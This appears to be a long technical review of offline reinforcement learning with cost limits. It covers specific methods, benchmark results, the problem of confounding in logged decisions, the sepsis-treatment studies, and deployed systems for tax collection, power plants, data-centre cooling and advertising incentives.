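Brahmanage and Kumar prove that a policy taking only permitted actions keeps its expected cost within the limit if the limit is achievable and the cost values are exact. In practice, the agent learns those values from the log. If the log wrongly shows that levies cause no complaints, the agent can levy a debtor every month and cause 1.08 complaints per case, three times the limit. The practical version also has no separate check to block forbidden actions. It trains on logged actions paired with budgets large enough to permit them, and relies on the policy staying close to these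 examples.

In a small grid world with known probabilities, BCRL stayed within the limit and earned slightly less than the best possible policy. The gap shrank as the agent's moves became more predictable.

### Safety first, then reward

LexiSafe gives low cost strict priority over reward. It first trains a policy to imitate the logged actions with the lowest estimated cost. It then adjusts the same policy to earn more reward, with a multiplier on cost so that the policy doesn't lose what it learned in the first phase. The two phases can alternate throughout training.

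Its weak point may be how it sets the multiplier. Yang and colleagues suggest estimating the policy's cost from random batches of the log, but the log records the costs of the clerks' decisions. If the clerks stayed within the limit, the multiplier could fall to zero while the new policy levies far more people than they did.

The paper also proves a bound on cost, but only for the policy from the safety phase. The bound doesn't cover the later adjustment for reward, which could raise the cost again. The bound is also too loose to use as a launch test. It contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)<sup>2</sup>, which is 40,000 at the experiments' discount factor of 0.995. The possible excess shrinks with the square root of the number of records, so it would take 1.6 billion records to cancel this factor alone.

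LexiSafe can also rank several kinds of harm. In a simulated driving task, Yang and colleagues gave crashes priority over speeding, then reversed the order. The agent met both limits either way. An ordinary offline agent with fixed penalties did not reliably meet them, even when the penalty for a crash was 5,000 times the penalty for speeding.

### Filters learned from a log

Most of the run-time filters described earlier need a model of the system or a simulator. V-OCBF learns the safety margin for a control barrier function from logged data instead. For a server room with a limit of 27°C, the margin in each state is

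$$B(s)=\min\left\{27-T(s),\;\max_a B(s')\right\}$$

where *T* is the temperature and *s*′ is the next state. If a room at 26.5°C reaches 27.2°C at the next step whatever the operator does, its margin is −0.2°C, although it is still 0.5°C below the limit. The log does not show the result of every action, so V-OCBF uses only the logged ones and gives more weight to those with better outcomes.

During operation, the filter corrects actions like the control barrier filters described earlier. It still needs a model of how the action affects the system at that moment to calculate each correction. Tayal and colleagues prove that the filter keeps the system safe at the next step, but only if the learned margin has no errors. They report substantially fewer violations than with other methods on several systems, including simulated robots.

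MoViL, the method in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), finds the safe states by repeated elimination, as the water tank shield did. The shield used a formal model, whereas MoViL trains a classifier on logged transitions.

Suppose a cooling unit takes two steps to restart, and the room warms by 0.4°C in each. MoViL would start with all temperatures up to 27°C. The first round would remove those above 26.6°C, and the second those above 26.2°C. Each round uses yes-or-no labels, so a violation many steps ahead counts as much as one at the next step. Methods that discount future harm give distant violations small values, which a neural network can easily get wrong.

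A second pair of networks estimates whether a proposed action leads to a state still on the list. If either estimate is too low, the agent falls back on the least costly of several candidate actions.

Wang and Zhang prove that the list can contain only safe states if transitions involve no chance and the classifier's errors are small enough. The method keeps a safe state only if the log contains enough examples of how to stay safe from there. Otherwise it may wrongly remove the state, along with earlier states that relied on it. According to the paper, the learned states agreed well with an independent calculation for a simple simulated car. MoViL met the average cost limit on all 17 robot and driving tasks and had the lowest average cost of the methods compared.

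### How often do these methods exceed the limit?

Most of these tests use DSRL, a benchmark that Liu, Guo and colleagues released in 2023. It contains logs for 38 simulated tasks: 21 robot tasks from Safety Gymnasium (the successor to Safety Gym), eight from Bullet Safety Gym and nine driving tasks. In some robot tasks, the robot must run without exceeding a speed limit, while in others it must find its way around hazards. The logs contain both safe and unsafe runs, with a cost recorded at every step. Researchers train a policy on a task's logs, run it in the simulator and divide its average cost by the limit, so a result above 1 is a violation.

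Three recent comparisons also include BC-Safe, which imitates only the logged runs that stayed within the limit, and three methods from 2025. CAPS switches between policies as the budget changes, CCAC gives the budget to the agent as an input, and LSPC learns which actions are safe before it maximises reward. The table shows on how many tasks each method's average cost was above the limit:

| Method | Haroon and Fleming, 15 tasks | Yang and colleagues, 12 tasks | Brahmanage and Kumar, 38 tasks |
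|---|---|---|---|
| COptiDICE | 13 | 8 | – |
| CPQ | 11 | 5 | – |
| CDT | 10 | – | 17 |
| BC-Safe | 3 | 3 | – |
| FISOR | – | 0 | – |
| LSPC | – | 0 | 18 |
| CCAC | – | – | 16 |
| CAPS | – | – | 4 |
| LexiSafe | – | 0 | – |
| BCRL | – | – | 0 |

BC-Safe does better than CPQ and COptiDICE in both comparisons that include them, so imitation is again a strong baseline. When Brahmanage and Kumar tested CDT, it again exceeded the limit on the same eight goal and button tasks.

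LSPC's results are much less consistent. It met the limit on all 12 tasks in tests by Yang and colleagues, four of whom had also developed LSPC, but exceeded it on six of those tasks in tests by Brahmanage and Kumar. One possible reason is that Brahmanage and Kumar scored LSPC's final policy. Choosing the best policy from the training run can improve the result, but it requires live tests. LexiSafe's and BCRL's perfect records come from tests by their own developers, so independent tests would be useful for them too.

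A low cost can also mean that the agent achieves little. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, FISOR's cost averaged 6% of the limit and its score was 0.42, on a scale where 1 is roughly the best return in the log. LexiSafe's cost was 56% of the limit and its score was 0.69. On the driving tasks, CCAC's cost was 7% of the limit, but its score was slightly below zero.

Averages can hide differences between cost limits as well as between runs. Brahmanage and Kumar averaged each result over three limits, so a policy could exceed the strictest one and still count as safe. For one of the button tasks, they report an average cost of 0.79 times the limit with a spread of 2.10, so some runs must have gone far over the limit.

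The DSRL logs also contain more harm than a careful organisation's records would. When Haroon and Fleming trained a policy to imitate everything in the log, it exceeded the limit on 13 of 15 tasks. The logs therefore give an agent many examples of what to avoid. A department whose clerks rarely caused complaints would have few such examples in its log, and good DSRL results don't show how well these methods would work there.

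### A test on records from real ships

Nearly all the evidence on offline learning with cost limits comes from logs of simulated systems, apart from some industrial deployments covered in a later section. Brahmanage and Kumar also trained BCRL on about two years of ship movements in the Singapore Strait. The agent had to steer a ship to its destination and incurred a cost when the ship came within 555 metres of another vessel. They then tested the policy in a simulator on the most crowded fifth of situations.

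| | Close encounters | Reached the destination |
|---|---|---|
| Real captains | 30% | 100% |
| BCRL | 26% | 88% |
| CAPS | 23% | 73% |
| LSPC | 17% | 23% |
| CCAC | 11% | 0% |

BCRL had slightly fewer close encounters than the captains, but it failed to arrive in about one case in eight. The other methods had even fewer, partly because they performed the task less well. The other ships in the simulator followed their recorded paths and couldn't react to the agent. A real captain might have moved out of its way, or made a manoeuvre that the agent had never seen.

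### Certifying the training data

Most of these methods need a cost for every step in the log. An organisation may not have this, but its staff may be able to judge which of two short recordings looks safer, or whether a whole case went over the limit. Haroon and Fleming use these simpler judgements to choose which records to imitate:

1. A neural network learns a safety score for each state from comparisons between short recordings.
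2. The program gives each full recording the average score of its states.
3. Staff check 200 randomly chosen recordings and mark whether each one exceeded the limit.
4. A statistical test uses these marks to decide how many of the highest-scoring recordings the agent can train on.
5. The agent imitates the selected recordings.

In the main experiments, the certificate allows at most 25% of the selected recordings to exceed the limit, with a 10% chance of error. The test starts with the top 15% of recordings, which should include about 30 of the 200 that staff checked. If just over a quarter of this selection were unsafe, staff would have slightly less than a 10% chance of finding four or fewer unsafe recordings among those 30. The program can therefore certify the selection if staff found at most four. It then adds lower-scoring recordings in stages until a test fails.

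If the first test fails, the program issues no certificate and falls back on a cautious selection. This happened on 11 of the 15 tasks. The trained policies stayed within the limit on 12 tasks, so most of the successes had no certificate.

The certificate covers only the recordings, so a policy trained on them can still exceed the limit. In a swimming task, 14.5% of the selected recordings exceeded the limit, below the 25% that a certificate would allow, but the policy's average cost was 58.9, against a limit of 20. BC-Safe trains only on recordings within the limit, yet its policies exceeded it on three of 20 tasks. Some of those recordings were only just within the limit, and small errors in imitation can push the policy over it.

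The 10% chance of error is the chance that the program issues a wrong certificate, counted over all trials, including those that end without one. If the program issues a certificate in half of all trials, up to 20% of its certificates could be wrong. On one running task, it issued a certificate in fewer than 1% of repeated trials, and every one of those certificates was wrong. Haroon and Fleming therefore recommend reporting how often the program would issue a certificate, along with the certificate itself.

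Cleaner data can still help other methods. When Haroon and Fleming retrained CDT on selections from the four certified tasks, it stayed within the limit in all 36 runs. When a looser certificate allowed 40% unsafe recordings, CDT again exceeded the limit on every navigation task for at least one selection. CDT favors recordings with high returns, which are often the remaining unsafe ones.

To certify a policy directly, Haroon and Fleming ran the finished policies in the simulator and counted the episodes that went over the limit. Across all 15 tasks, 22% of episodes did, compared with 63% for policies that imitated the whole log. An organisation without a simulator would have to collect those episodes on live cases. The safety judgements in these experiments also came from the simulator's cost records. Haroon and Fleming added artificial errors to them, but did not test how well people would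 make the same judgements.

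## What do decision records leave out?

Clerks often know things about a debtor that they never write down. If those things affect both what the clerks do and how much the debtor pays, an agent that learns from the log can badly misjudge an action, even if the log records that action thousands of times. Logs also lack the outcomes of rejected cases, and the reward they record may be a poor measure of what the organisation wants.

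### A levy that looks better than it is

Suppose half of all debtors have money in the bank. The clerks know which ones, but their system has no field for it. A levy collects $200 from a debtor with money and nothing from one without, while a call collects $100 from anyone. The clerks levy 90% of the debtors with money and 10% of the rest. For 1,000 debtors, this gives:

| | Levies | Collected by levy | Calls | Collected by call |
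|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money in the bank | 450 | $90,000 | 50 | $5,000 |
| No money | 50 | $0 | 450 | $45,000 |
| All debtors | 500 | $90,000 | 500 | $50,000 |

The agent can learn only from the bottom row, where a levy brings in $180 on average and a call brings in $100. It therefore levies everyone and collects $100 per debtor, which is $80 less than its estimate and $40 less than the clerks' $140. The bank balance is a confounder, an unrecorded factor that influenced both the decision and the outcome.

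Importance weighting leads to the same error. Based on the log alone, every levy appears to have had a propensity of 50%, but the real propensities were 90% and 10%. Using those would give the correct estimate of $100 for levying everyone.

A larger log only makes the department more certain of the wrong answer. The 95% confidence interval for the value of a levy runs from about $175 to $185 with 500 levies, and from $179.80 to $180.20 with 500,000. The safeguards described earlier don't correct the error either. The log contains plenty of levies, so a pessimistic agent wouldn't avoid them, and a release test would easily pass a policy with a lower bound of about $176 against the clerks' $140.

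No algorithm can solve this problem from the log alone, because a second department could produce the same log under different conditions. Its clerks would choose between calls and levies by coin toss, and a levy would collect $200 from a random 90% of debtors and nothing from the others. In that department, levying everyone really would collect an average of $180 per debtor.

Confounding has misled researchers in both medicine and business. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) reports that an observational study linked hormone replacement therapy to a 40–50% lower incidence of coronary heart disease, but researchers had to stop the hormone arm of a parallel randomised trial early because it had dangerously many cases of the disease. Search advertising on eBay looked effective in observational studies that did not account for customers' loyalty or intention to buy,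 but a randomised trial showed that the apparent effect was spurious.

The bias can also grow with every decision. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which actions have no effect. In a debt collection version, half of debtors eventually pay $100 whatever the department does, and the other half pay nothing. Each month, clerks levy 60% of the payers and 40% of the others, and call the rest. Payers make up 60% of the debtors levied in the first month and 98% of those levied ten months in a row. An estimate based on the log would therefore be that constant levies collect $98 per debtor on average and constant calls $2, when both would collect $50.

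### How strong would the confounder have to be?

An analyst who can't remove the bias can still calculate how large it might be. Kallus and Zhou use a sensitivity model, which limits how far the true propensity, *e*, can be from the propensity estimated from the log, *ê*:

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma}\;\le\;\frac{e/(1-e)}{\hat e/(1-\hat e)}\;\le\;\Gamma$$

The fractions *e*/(1 − *e*) and *ê*/(1 − *ê*) are odds. If Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. If Γ is 3 and the estimated propensity is 50%, the true propensity can be anywhere from 25% to 75%.

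The analyst then looks for the propensities within this range that make the new policy look worst. For levies, the worst case is that the $200 levies had a propensity of 75% and the $0 levies had one of 25%. Their weights are then 1.33 and 4. Out of every ten levies, nine brought in $200 and one brought in nothing, so the weighted average is

$$\frac{9\times 1.33\times 200+1\times 4\times 0}{9\times 1.33+1\times 4}=150$$

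Other values of Γ give these results:

| Γ | Possible true propensity of a levy | Lowest possible value of levying everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $180 |
| 2 | 33% to 67% | $164 |
| 3 | 25% to 75% | $150 |
| 4 | 20% to 80% | $138 |
| 9 | 10% to 90% | $100 |

Levying everyone is sure to beat the clerks' $140 only if Γ is below about 3.9. Γ is 9 in this example, but the department can't learn that from the log. It could ask the clerks what else they consider. Or it could measure how much a recorded factor, such as the size of the debt, changes the odds of a levy, and judge whether an unrecorded factor could matter more.

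Kallus and Zhou also train policies this way, choosing the one with the best worst-case improvement over a baseline. They prove that the result is no worse than the baseline, apart from a sampling error that shrinks as the log grows. The proof requires Γ to be large enough and every action to have had a real chance of being chosen in every kind of case. The choice of baseline matters. With Γ at 5, levying everyone is worth at least $129, which is more than the value of calling everyone but not more than the value of the clerks' own decisions. The clerks use information that the agent doesn't have, so a policy can improve on every simple rule and still be worse than the people it replaces.

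The bounds quickly become too wide to be useful as cases get longer. Namkoong and colleagues get narrower ones by assuming that a hidden factor affects only one decision and that staff base the others on recorded information. They tested this in a simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, where an unrecorded condition influenced whether doctors gave antibiotics at the start. They define Γ by comparing the odds for two patients with different hidden conditions, so it would be 81 for the clerks instead of 9. The true value in the simulation was 5. Their method could show that starting with antibiotics was better for any Γ up to 5.6, while a simpler bound could show this only up to 1.75. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) derives bounds for cases with no fixed end and demonstrates them on a small grid world.

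### Finding the real effect

The most direct remedy is to record the missing factor. If the clerks noted who had money, an agent could levy those debtors and call the others, collecting $150 per debtor, which is more than the clerks collect. But the department may not know everything its clerks consider.

Another option is an instrument, which Rawat defines as something that changes the treatment without directly changing the outcome. Suppose the department randomly assigns cases to two teams. Team A behaves like the clerks above. Team B treats debtors with money the same way but levies 30% of those without, instead of 10%. Team B therefore levies 60% of its debtors instead of 50%, and collects $130 per debtor instead of $140. The ten extra levies per 100 debtors reduce collections by $1,000, or $100 per extra levy, although from the log a levy appeared to collect $80 more than a call.

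This works only if the teams differ in nothing else that affects payment. If Team B is also ruder on the phone, the estimated effect of levies will include the effect of rudeness. The result also applies only to debtors whom the teams treat differently, and here none of those debtors have money. Across all debtors, a levy and a call each bring in $100 on average.

The department can instead randomise a small share of its decisions. If it tosses a coin for 500 of its 10,000 debtors each month, about 250 of them face a random levy. After one month, the 95% confidence interval for the value of a levy is roughly $88 to $112, which rules out $180. Random decisions collect $100 per case instead of $140, so the test costs about $20,000 a month out of $1.4 million. It also imposes levies on some people whom a clerk would have spared, so the department may want to exclude cases where a levy could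 do serious harm. The clerks must also follow the coin, because the confounding returns if they quietly override it for debtors they know to be broke.

### Outcomes of rejected cases

A lender learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. Suppose 1,000 people with low credit scores apply, and loan officers approve the 100 who make the best impression in an interview. Five percent of them default. If the other 900 had received loans, 20% would have defaulted, but nobody observes this.

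If a repaid loan earns $300 and a default loses $2,000, the log data give an estimated profit of $185 per loan to this group. An agent might therefore approve all 1,000 applicants and expect a profit of $185,000. The applicants' real default rate is 18.5%, so the lender would lose about $125,000.

Without further assumptions, the 900 rejected applicants could all have repaid or all have defaulted, so the overall default rate could be anything from 0.5% to 90.5%. Namkoong and colleagues likewise find that bounds assuming only a known range of outcomes are usually too wide to show which action is better.

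A lender that approves too many people soon sees the defaults, but wrongly rejecting a whole group can go unnoticed for much longer. The lender gets no new data about that group, so retraining on later records won't correct the error. To get that data, it could approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally reject. In this example, 100 such loans would lose about $16,000 on average. Smaller loans would reduce the cost, but people may repay them more reliably than large ones, so the results might not apply to larger loans.

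### Rewards that stand in for the real aim

Organisations often reward an agent for something they can measure quickly. A collections department might count the dollars collected within a month, although it cares about what people pay over several years. Suppose a levy brings in $160 this month, but one in five levied debtors loses a home or job as a result and pays $500 less later. The levy is then worth $60 on average, while a call is worth $100. An agent that maximises this month's dollars will still choose the levy.

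Randomising decisions doesn't solve this problem. An experiment that measured only the first month would correctly show that levies collect more in that month, but the result would support the wrong policy. The department has to follow some cases long enough to check whether its quick measure agrees with the outcome it cares about.

### Past discrimination

An agent trained on a log of unfair decisions can learn to be unfair. Suppose clerks imposed levies on residents of one district twice as often as on other debtors with the same payment history. An agent that imitates the clerks will do the same, and offline methods that stay close to the logged actions tend to as well.

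An agent that maximises money can also inherit the bias through the state. If the state includes the number of earlier levies, residents of that district look like more difficult debtors because of how the clerks treated them. Removing the district field may not help, since the agent can often infer the district from other fields.

The recorded measure of harm can also be biased. If people in one district complain half as often about the same harm, perhaps because the form is only in English, each levy there would count half as much toward an agent's 3% limit on complaints. The agent would then levy that district first.

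One response is counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person would have received the same decision if they had belonged to another group. In the example, the department would have to change the group label and also estimate how many earlier levies the same debtor would have had in another district. *PyCFRL* (Zhang et al., 2026) provides a software library for offline reinforcement learning that pursues this aim by adjusting the log before training. Any such adjustment depends on assumptions about how group membership affected the records. The log alone can't confirm those assumptions, and the adjustment can't recover complaints that nobody made.

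### Learning to treat sepsis

Sepsis treatment suits offline learning because doctors make many decisions per patient, hospitals record most of them, and the best treatment is uncertain. In 2018, Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. It sorts patients into 750 states and chooses among 25 dose combinations every four hours.

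The system's policy came from only about 17,000 intensive care stays, and the researchers used about 79,000 others to test it, although Imperial BRC (2018), a research centre involved in the project, announced that the system had seen nearly 100,000 patients. Mortality was lowest when doctors had given doses that matched the system's recommendations. Best Practice AI's *Researchers develop a model to provide individualised and clinically interpretable treatment decisions* presents this result as evidence that the system is reliable.

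Patients whose doses match the recommendation can have lower mortality even if the doses make no difference. Suppose half of patients are severely ill and 40% of them die, compared with 10% of the others. If doctors' doses match the recommendation for 80% of the milder cases and 20% of the severe ones, mortality is 16% among patients whose doses match and 34% among the rest. Researchers can adjust for recorded measures of severity, but not for signs that a doctor noticed and didn't record.

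In *Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning systems have access to everything that influenced the doctors' decisions. They also warned that a large database may contain few patients whose whole course of treatment resembles what the new policy would recommend. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) examined the AI Clinician's recommendations for individual patients and questioned whether it had learned optimal treatment. Komorowski and colleagues responded to their reviewers that year with a more detailed account of their methods. The added detail made the work easier to assess, but it couldn't show what would happen to patients whose doctors followed the AI Clinician's advice.

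The team had planned to test the system in British hospitals. The first study, set out in Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system*, covered four intensive care units and tested whether the software worked reliably. According to Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, this study showed patient data to off-duty doctors, so it could not affect anyone's treatment. A second study was to run the system at the bedside in real time. Its registry entry, *AI Clinician XP2*, lists a target of 64 participants and an unknown status, and was last updated in February 2023. The second study was observational and far too small to detect a plausible effect on deaths.

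### The vasopressin studies

Patients in septic shock, when sepsis causes dangerously low blood pressure, usually receive norepinephrine first, and doctors disagree about when to add a second drug, vasopressin. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) later studied this narrower question in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*. They trained an agent on 3,608 patients to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin, then tested the agent's rule, called OVISS, on the records of 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

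The rule would have given vasopressin to 87% of these patients, whereas their doctors gave it to 31%. It would also have started vasopressin while patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine than when doctors started it. After adjustment for recorded differences, patients whose treatment agreed with the rule had 19% lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

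Kalimouttou and colleagues took confounding seriously and calculated an E-value, which measures how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain the whole result. Because deaths were common, the odds ratio of 0.81 corresponds to a risk ratio of about 0.9, or 1.11 when inverted:

$$E=1.11+\sqrt{1.11\times(1.11-1)}\approx 1.46$$

A hidden factor that raised both the chance of agreement with the rule and the chance of survival by 46% could therefore account for the result. By the same formula, increases of about 27% would be enough to make it statistically insignificant. Neither figure is large. The data did not include the source of infection or how soon doctors controlled it, and Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, note that antibiotics were also missing.

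The reward is another concern. According to Murray and colleagues, a death counted as −20 and a reduction in norepinephrine as +1, so repeated small rewards could outweigh the penalty for death. The discount factor was 0.99 per hour, so a death at the end of the five days would count as only about −6 at the start, and seven early reductions in norepinephrine would outweigh it. Vasopressin tends to reduce the need for norepinephrine, so the agent could have learned to favour it even if it saved no lives. The result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers weighted all parts of the reward equally, or when they used two-hour steps. However, equal weights make death count for even less, so a better test would be to make death outweigh everything else.

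A randomised trial has since tested earlier vasopressin, though not the OVISS rule itself. Peltan, Groat and colleagues (2025), in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic*, describe how 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternated monthly between two strategies. One recommended vasopressin once other vasopressors reached a dose equivalent to 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute, and the other recommended it at 0.4. Each hospital's starting strategy was chosen at random, so hidden differences between patients should largely balance out.

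HealthDay's *Initiating Vasopressin at Lower Threshold Does Not Reduce Septic Shock Mortality* (2026) reports that, among 3,959 patients, 31.8% died within 28 days under the early strategy and 33.0% under the late one. If the groups were about equal in size, the margin of error on this 1.2-percentage-point difference is roughly 3 points, so a modest benefit or a small harm remains possible.

Vasopressin use in the trial also differed less between the two strategies than their thresholds suggest. Among the patients most likely to be affected, 68.0% received vasopressin under the early strategy and 42.7% under the late one. A rule that picks the right moment for each patient might still do better than a fixed threshold. But the trial does not support the simpler reading of OVISS, that starting vasopressin earlier and more often would save many lives. Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomised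 trials before anyone uses their rule at the bedside.

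## What happened when organisations put such agents to work?

Organisations have used these methods to collect taxes, burn coal, cool servers, pay people to watch advertisements, help users log in and bid for advertising space. All six published accounts discussed here report an improvement. Companies ran A/B tests on the three online services, so the evidence for those is stronger than for the tax department and the two industrial systems, where evaluations mostly compared one period with another.

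### Tax collection in New York

New York State's tax department, a real counterpart to the collections department in the earlier examples, collects more than $1 billion a year in overdue taxes. In December 2009 it started using a system built with IBM to choose the next step for each debtor. Before that, according to *Tax Collections Optimization for New York State* (Miller, Weatherwax and colleagues, 2012), all cases in the call centre followed the same path. Staff telephoned the debtor, then filed a warrant (a legal claim on the debtor's property), and then imposed a levy if they could find money to take.

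State law doesn't allow a levy without an earlier warrant, so the value of a warrant depends partly on what the department can do afterwards. The developers therefore treated collections as a CMDP. They trained the system on about a million records from a few hundred thousand taxpayers, with roughly 200 features describing each taxpayer's debts, payments and past treatment. Training repeats two steps:

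1. A regression program divides debtors into segments in which each action has a similar effect, and estimates the long-term value of each action.
2. A linear program allocates actions to the segments so that the department collects as much as possible within its limits. The value of this allocation goes into the targets for the next round.

This resembles fitted Q-iteration, except that debtors compete for the same staff, so a warrant today is worth less if the department will have no time for levies next month.

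The system has two main kinds of limit. One is staff time, estimated at 0.14 hours for a telephone call and 0.09 hours for a levy. The other is a list of about 300 legal and business rules, which remove forbidden actions before the system chooses. For example, the department must not send a letter to someone with an active promise to pay within 30 days. Managers can also cap the number of actions of each type. None of these is a limit on complaints or hardship, so "constrained" has a narrower meaning here than in the invented example.

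The system had apparently learned to issue warrants where a levy could follow. In one segment of debtors who had no warrant but had at least one source of money that a levy could reach, it allocated warrants to 5,103 and no action to 152.

Collections rose by $83 million, or 8.22%, from 2009 to 2010, compared with 2–4% in a typical year. The department also issued 9% fewer warrants and 3% fewer levies. *Optimizing Debt Collections Using Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Abe, Melville and colleagues, 2011) reports that 35,000 fewer taxpayers faced these actions as a result. The money collected rose by 22% per warrant and 11% per levy. Together, these figures imply that total income rose by about 11% from warrants and 8% from levies, so the department did more than drop its least productive cases.

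However, this is a before-and-after comparison without a control group, and other things changed too. Collections had already risen by 6% in 2009, when banks began matching their account holders to the department's list of debtors. The economy was starting to recover, and the call centre was short of staff for much of 2010. Miller and colleagues had expected these conditions to hold collections back and forecast a rise of only 3%. The low forecast makes the result more impressive but doesn't identify its cause, because a recovery could also have helped debtors pay.

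They attribute $40–50 million of the first-year increase to the system. The estimate depends heavily on what would have happened without it:

| Assumed growth without the system | Increase left to explain |
|---|---|
| 2% | $63 million |
| 4% | $43 million |
| 6%, as in 2009 | $22 million |

The department could have kept a random tenth of its debtors on the old rules. It would also have had to reserve a tenth of its staff hours for those debtors. Otherwise, the new system could have used up staff time that the old rules needed and made the old rules look worse.

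The published results cover revenue and enforcement, not complaints or hardship. Fewer levies probably meant less harm overall, but the totals don't show whether some groups of debtors faced more levies.

### Advice for coal plants

*DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that recommends settings for coal-fired power plants, and reports that four large plants in China had deployed it by the time of publication. The system learns from one to two years of operating records, which cover more than 800 sensors and about 100 controls. Sampling these every 20 to 30 seconds gives one to two million records per unit.

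The system first learns a simulator with linked parts for crushing the coal, burning it and circulating steam. An agent then trains on a mix of real and simulated data. It discards a prediction if small changes to the inputs would change it a lot, and lowers the reward for situations that are rare in the real data. The reward puts 80% of its weight on combustion efficiency and 20% on cutting nitrogen oxides, which pollute the air.

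The safety constraint is a cost limit enforced with a multiplier. The cost is a weighted sum of breaches of the plant's requirements for power output, pressure and temperature. Because the limit applies to the sum, the agent could breach the pressure requirement more often if it breached the temperature requirement less. Setting a separate limit for each requirement would prevent this.

The paper gives live results for one plant, in Nanning. Operators followed the system's recommendations in three tests of 1 to 1.5 hours at different power levels. The largest efficiency gains over the initial value were 0.52%, 0.31% and 0.48%. The developers estimate that a 0.5% gain would save a 600-megawatt unit more than 4,000 tons of coal a year.

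But the reported gain is the highest point in each test, which can be partly luck. If efficiency readings varied around an unchanged average with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, the highest of 60 independent readings would be about 0.23 points above that average. Lower unburned carbon in the ash and cooler exhaust gas make a real improvement more plausible. Still, operators may run a plant better when researchers are watching, so a fairer comparison would have included hours in which they received the same attention but no advice.

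These tests provide little evidence about safety. Zhan and colleagues report that nitrogen oxide levels stayed relatively stable, but they don't count breaches of the pressure or temperature limits. They tested the cost limit separately on a simulated robot with a limit on the force in its joints.

### Cooling a data centre

Two of the same researchers later worked on an agent that controlled equipment directly. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes tests in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China. Every five minutes, the agent set the fan speeds and water valves of the air-cooling units. It had learned from about 320,000 records, covering 20 months in one room and 15 months in the other.

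The learning method is a version of TD3+BC, which keeps the agent's actions close to those in the log. It adds a model of how heat moves through the room and penalises actions for which the model's forward and backward predictions disagree. The penalty uses a basic symmetry of physics to learn more from a small log. The data centre's operator introduced the agent in stages. It controlled four units per room at first, then six, and finally all ten or eleven. Until then, the existing controllers ran the others.

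The agent had no separate cost limit. Its reward instead included a penalty for each temperature sensor in the cold aisles, the passages that supply cool air to the servers. With a limit of 25°C, the penalty at temperature *T* is

$$\beta\,\ln\left(1+e^{\,T-25}\right)$$

where β is a fixed weight. Before weighting, the penalty is 0.31 at 24°C, 0.69 at 25°C and 1.31 at 26°C. It rises smoothly and doesn't jump at the limit, so a large enough energy saving could outweigh a breach.

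A fixed penalty made the collections agent switch between levying everyone and levying nobody. Cooling may be easier to control with a fixed penalty because fan power rises with the cube of the speed. Slowing a fan from 100% to 90% of full speed saves 27% of its full power, but slowing it from 50% to 40% saves only 6%. Because each further cut saves less while the heat penalty grows, the best speed changes gradually with β. When the researchers multiplied the temperature penalty by 5 and by 10 on a small test system with 22 servers, energy use changed little and no six-hour run exceeded the limit.

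In the commercial rooms, the agent reduced the air-cooling units' energy use, relative to the servers' energy use, by 14–21%. These percentages cover only the air-cooling units, which used far less energy than the servers. In the room with the larger saving in kilowatts, the units' average power fell from about 37 to 30 kilowatts, while the servers used about 600. The measure also leaves out the equipment that chills the water, which could have used more energy because the agent tended to slow the fans and open the water valves further. Pump speeds and water temperatures stayed about the same when the agent took over, so any such increase was probably small.

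The researchers compared selected periods with similar server loads. The largest savings, 20% and 21%, come from comparing October and November with two days in May. In a better comparison, the researchers ran the agent for two weeks from mid-June and the old controllers for the next two weeks. The agent used less cooling energy at every server load. The result would be stronger if the researchers had randomly assigned controllers to days.

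### What 2,000 hours without a violation show

Zhan and colleagues report no temperature violations in more than 2,000 hours of operation. A clean record of this length still leaves room for some violations. If each hour independently has a probability *p* of containing one, the chance of seeing none in 2,000 hours is (1 − *p*)<sup>2000</sup>. The highest rate consistent with the record at 95% confidence satisfies

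$$(1-p)^{2000}=0.05,\qquad p\approx 0.0015$$

A year has 8,760 hours, so the record would still be consistent with about 13 violating hours a year. To reduce this figure to one, the agent would need to run continuously for about 26,000 hours, or three years, without a violation.

Real hours are not independent, because a hot afternoon or a failed pump affects several in a row, so 2,000 consecutive hours contain less information than 2,000 independent ones. If days are independent instead, the record covers about 83 of them and is consistent with up to about 13 days a year with at least one violation. Neither calculation covers conditions that didn't occur during the tests, such as a rare equipment failure.

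The old controllers also stayed below 25°C during their two-week run. The results therefore suggest that the agent saved energy with no obvious loss of safety, but they don't show that it was safer than the old controllers.

### Paying people to watch advertisements

ByteDance, which runs the Chinese video app Douyin, offers users a small bonus for watching an ad to the end. It must promise the bonus before it knows how much the advertiser will pay. A generous offer may also make users expect more next time. A user can receive 6 to 20 offers in about an hour, and the offers stop if one does not lead to an ad view.

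*Learning to Allocate Incentives for Incentivized Advertising via Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes how a company trained agents to set users' bonuses. The main log contained about 400 million records. The company had randomly raised or lowered the bonuses in it by up to 50%, so it provided evidence about a range of amounts for similar users.

The developers also tested for extrapolation error outside such a range. They trained a scoring model only on real business records with bonuses within 20% of the old policy's, then used it to predict ad revenue for the rest. Its error rose from 30% of actual revenue to 99%, even though the remaining bonuses were only moderately unusual.

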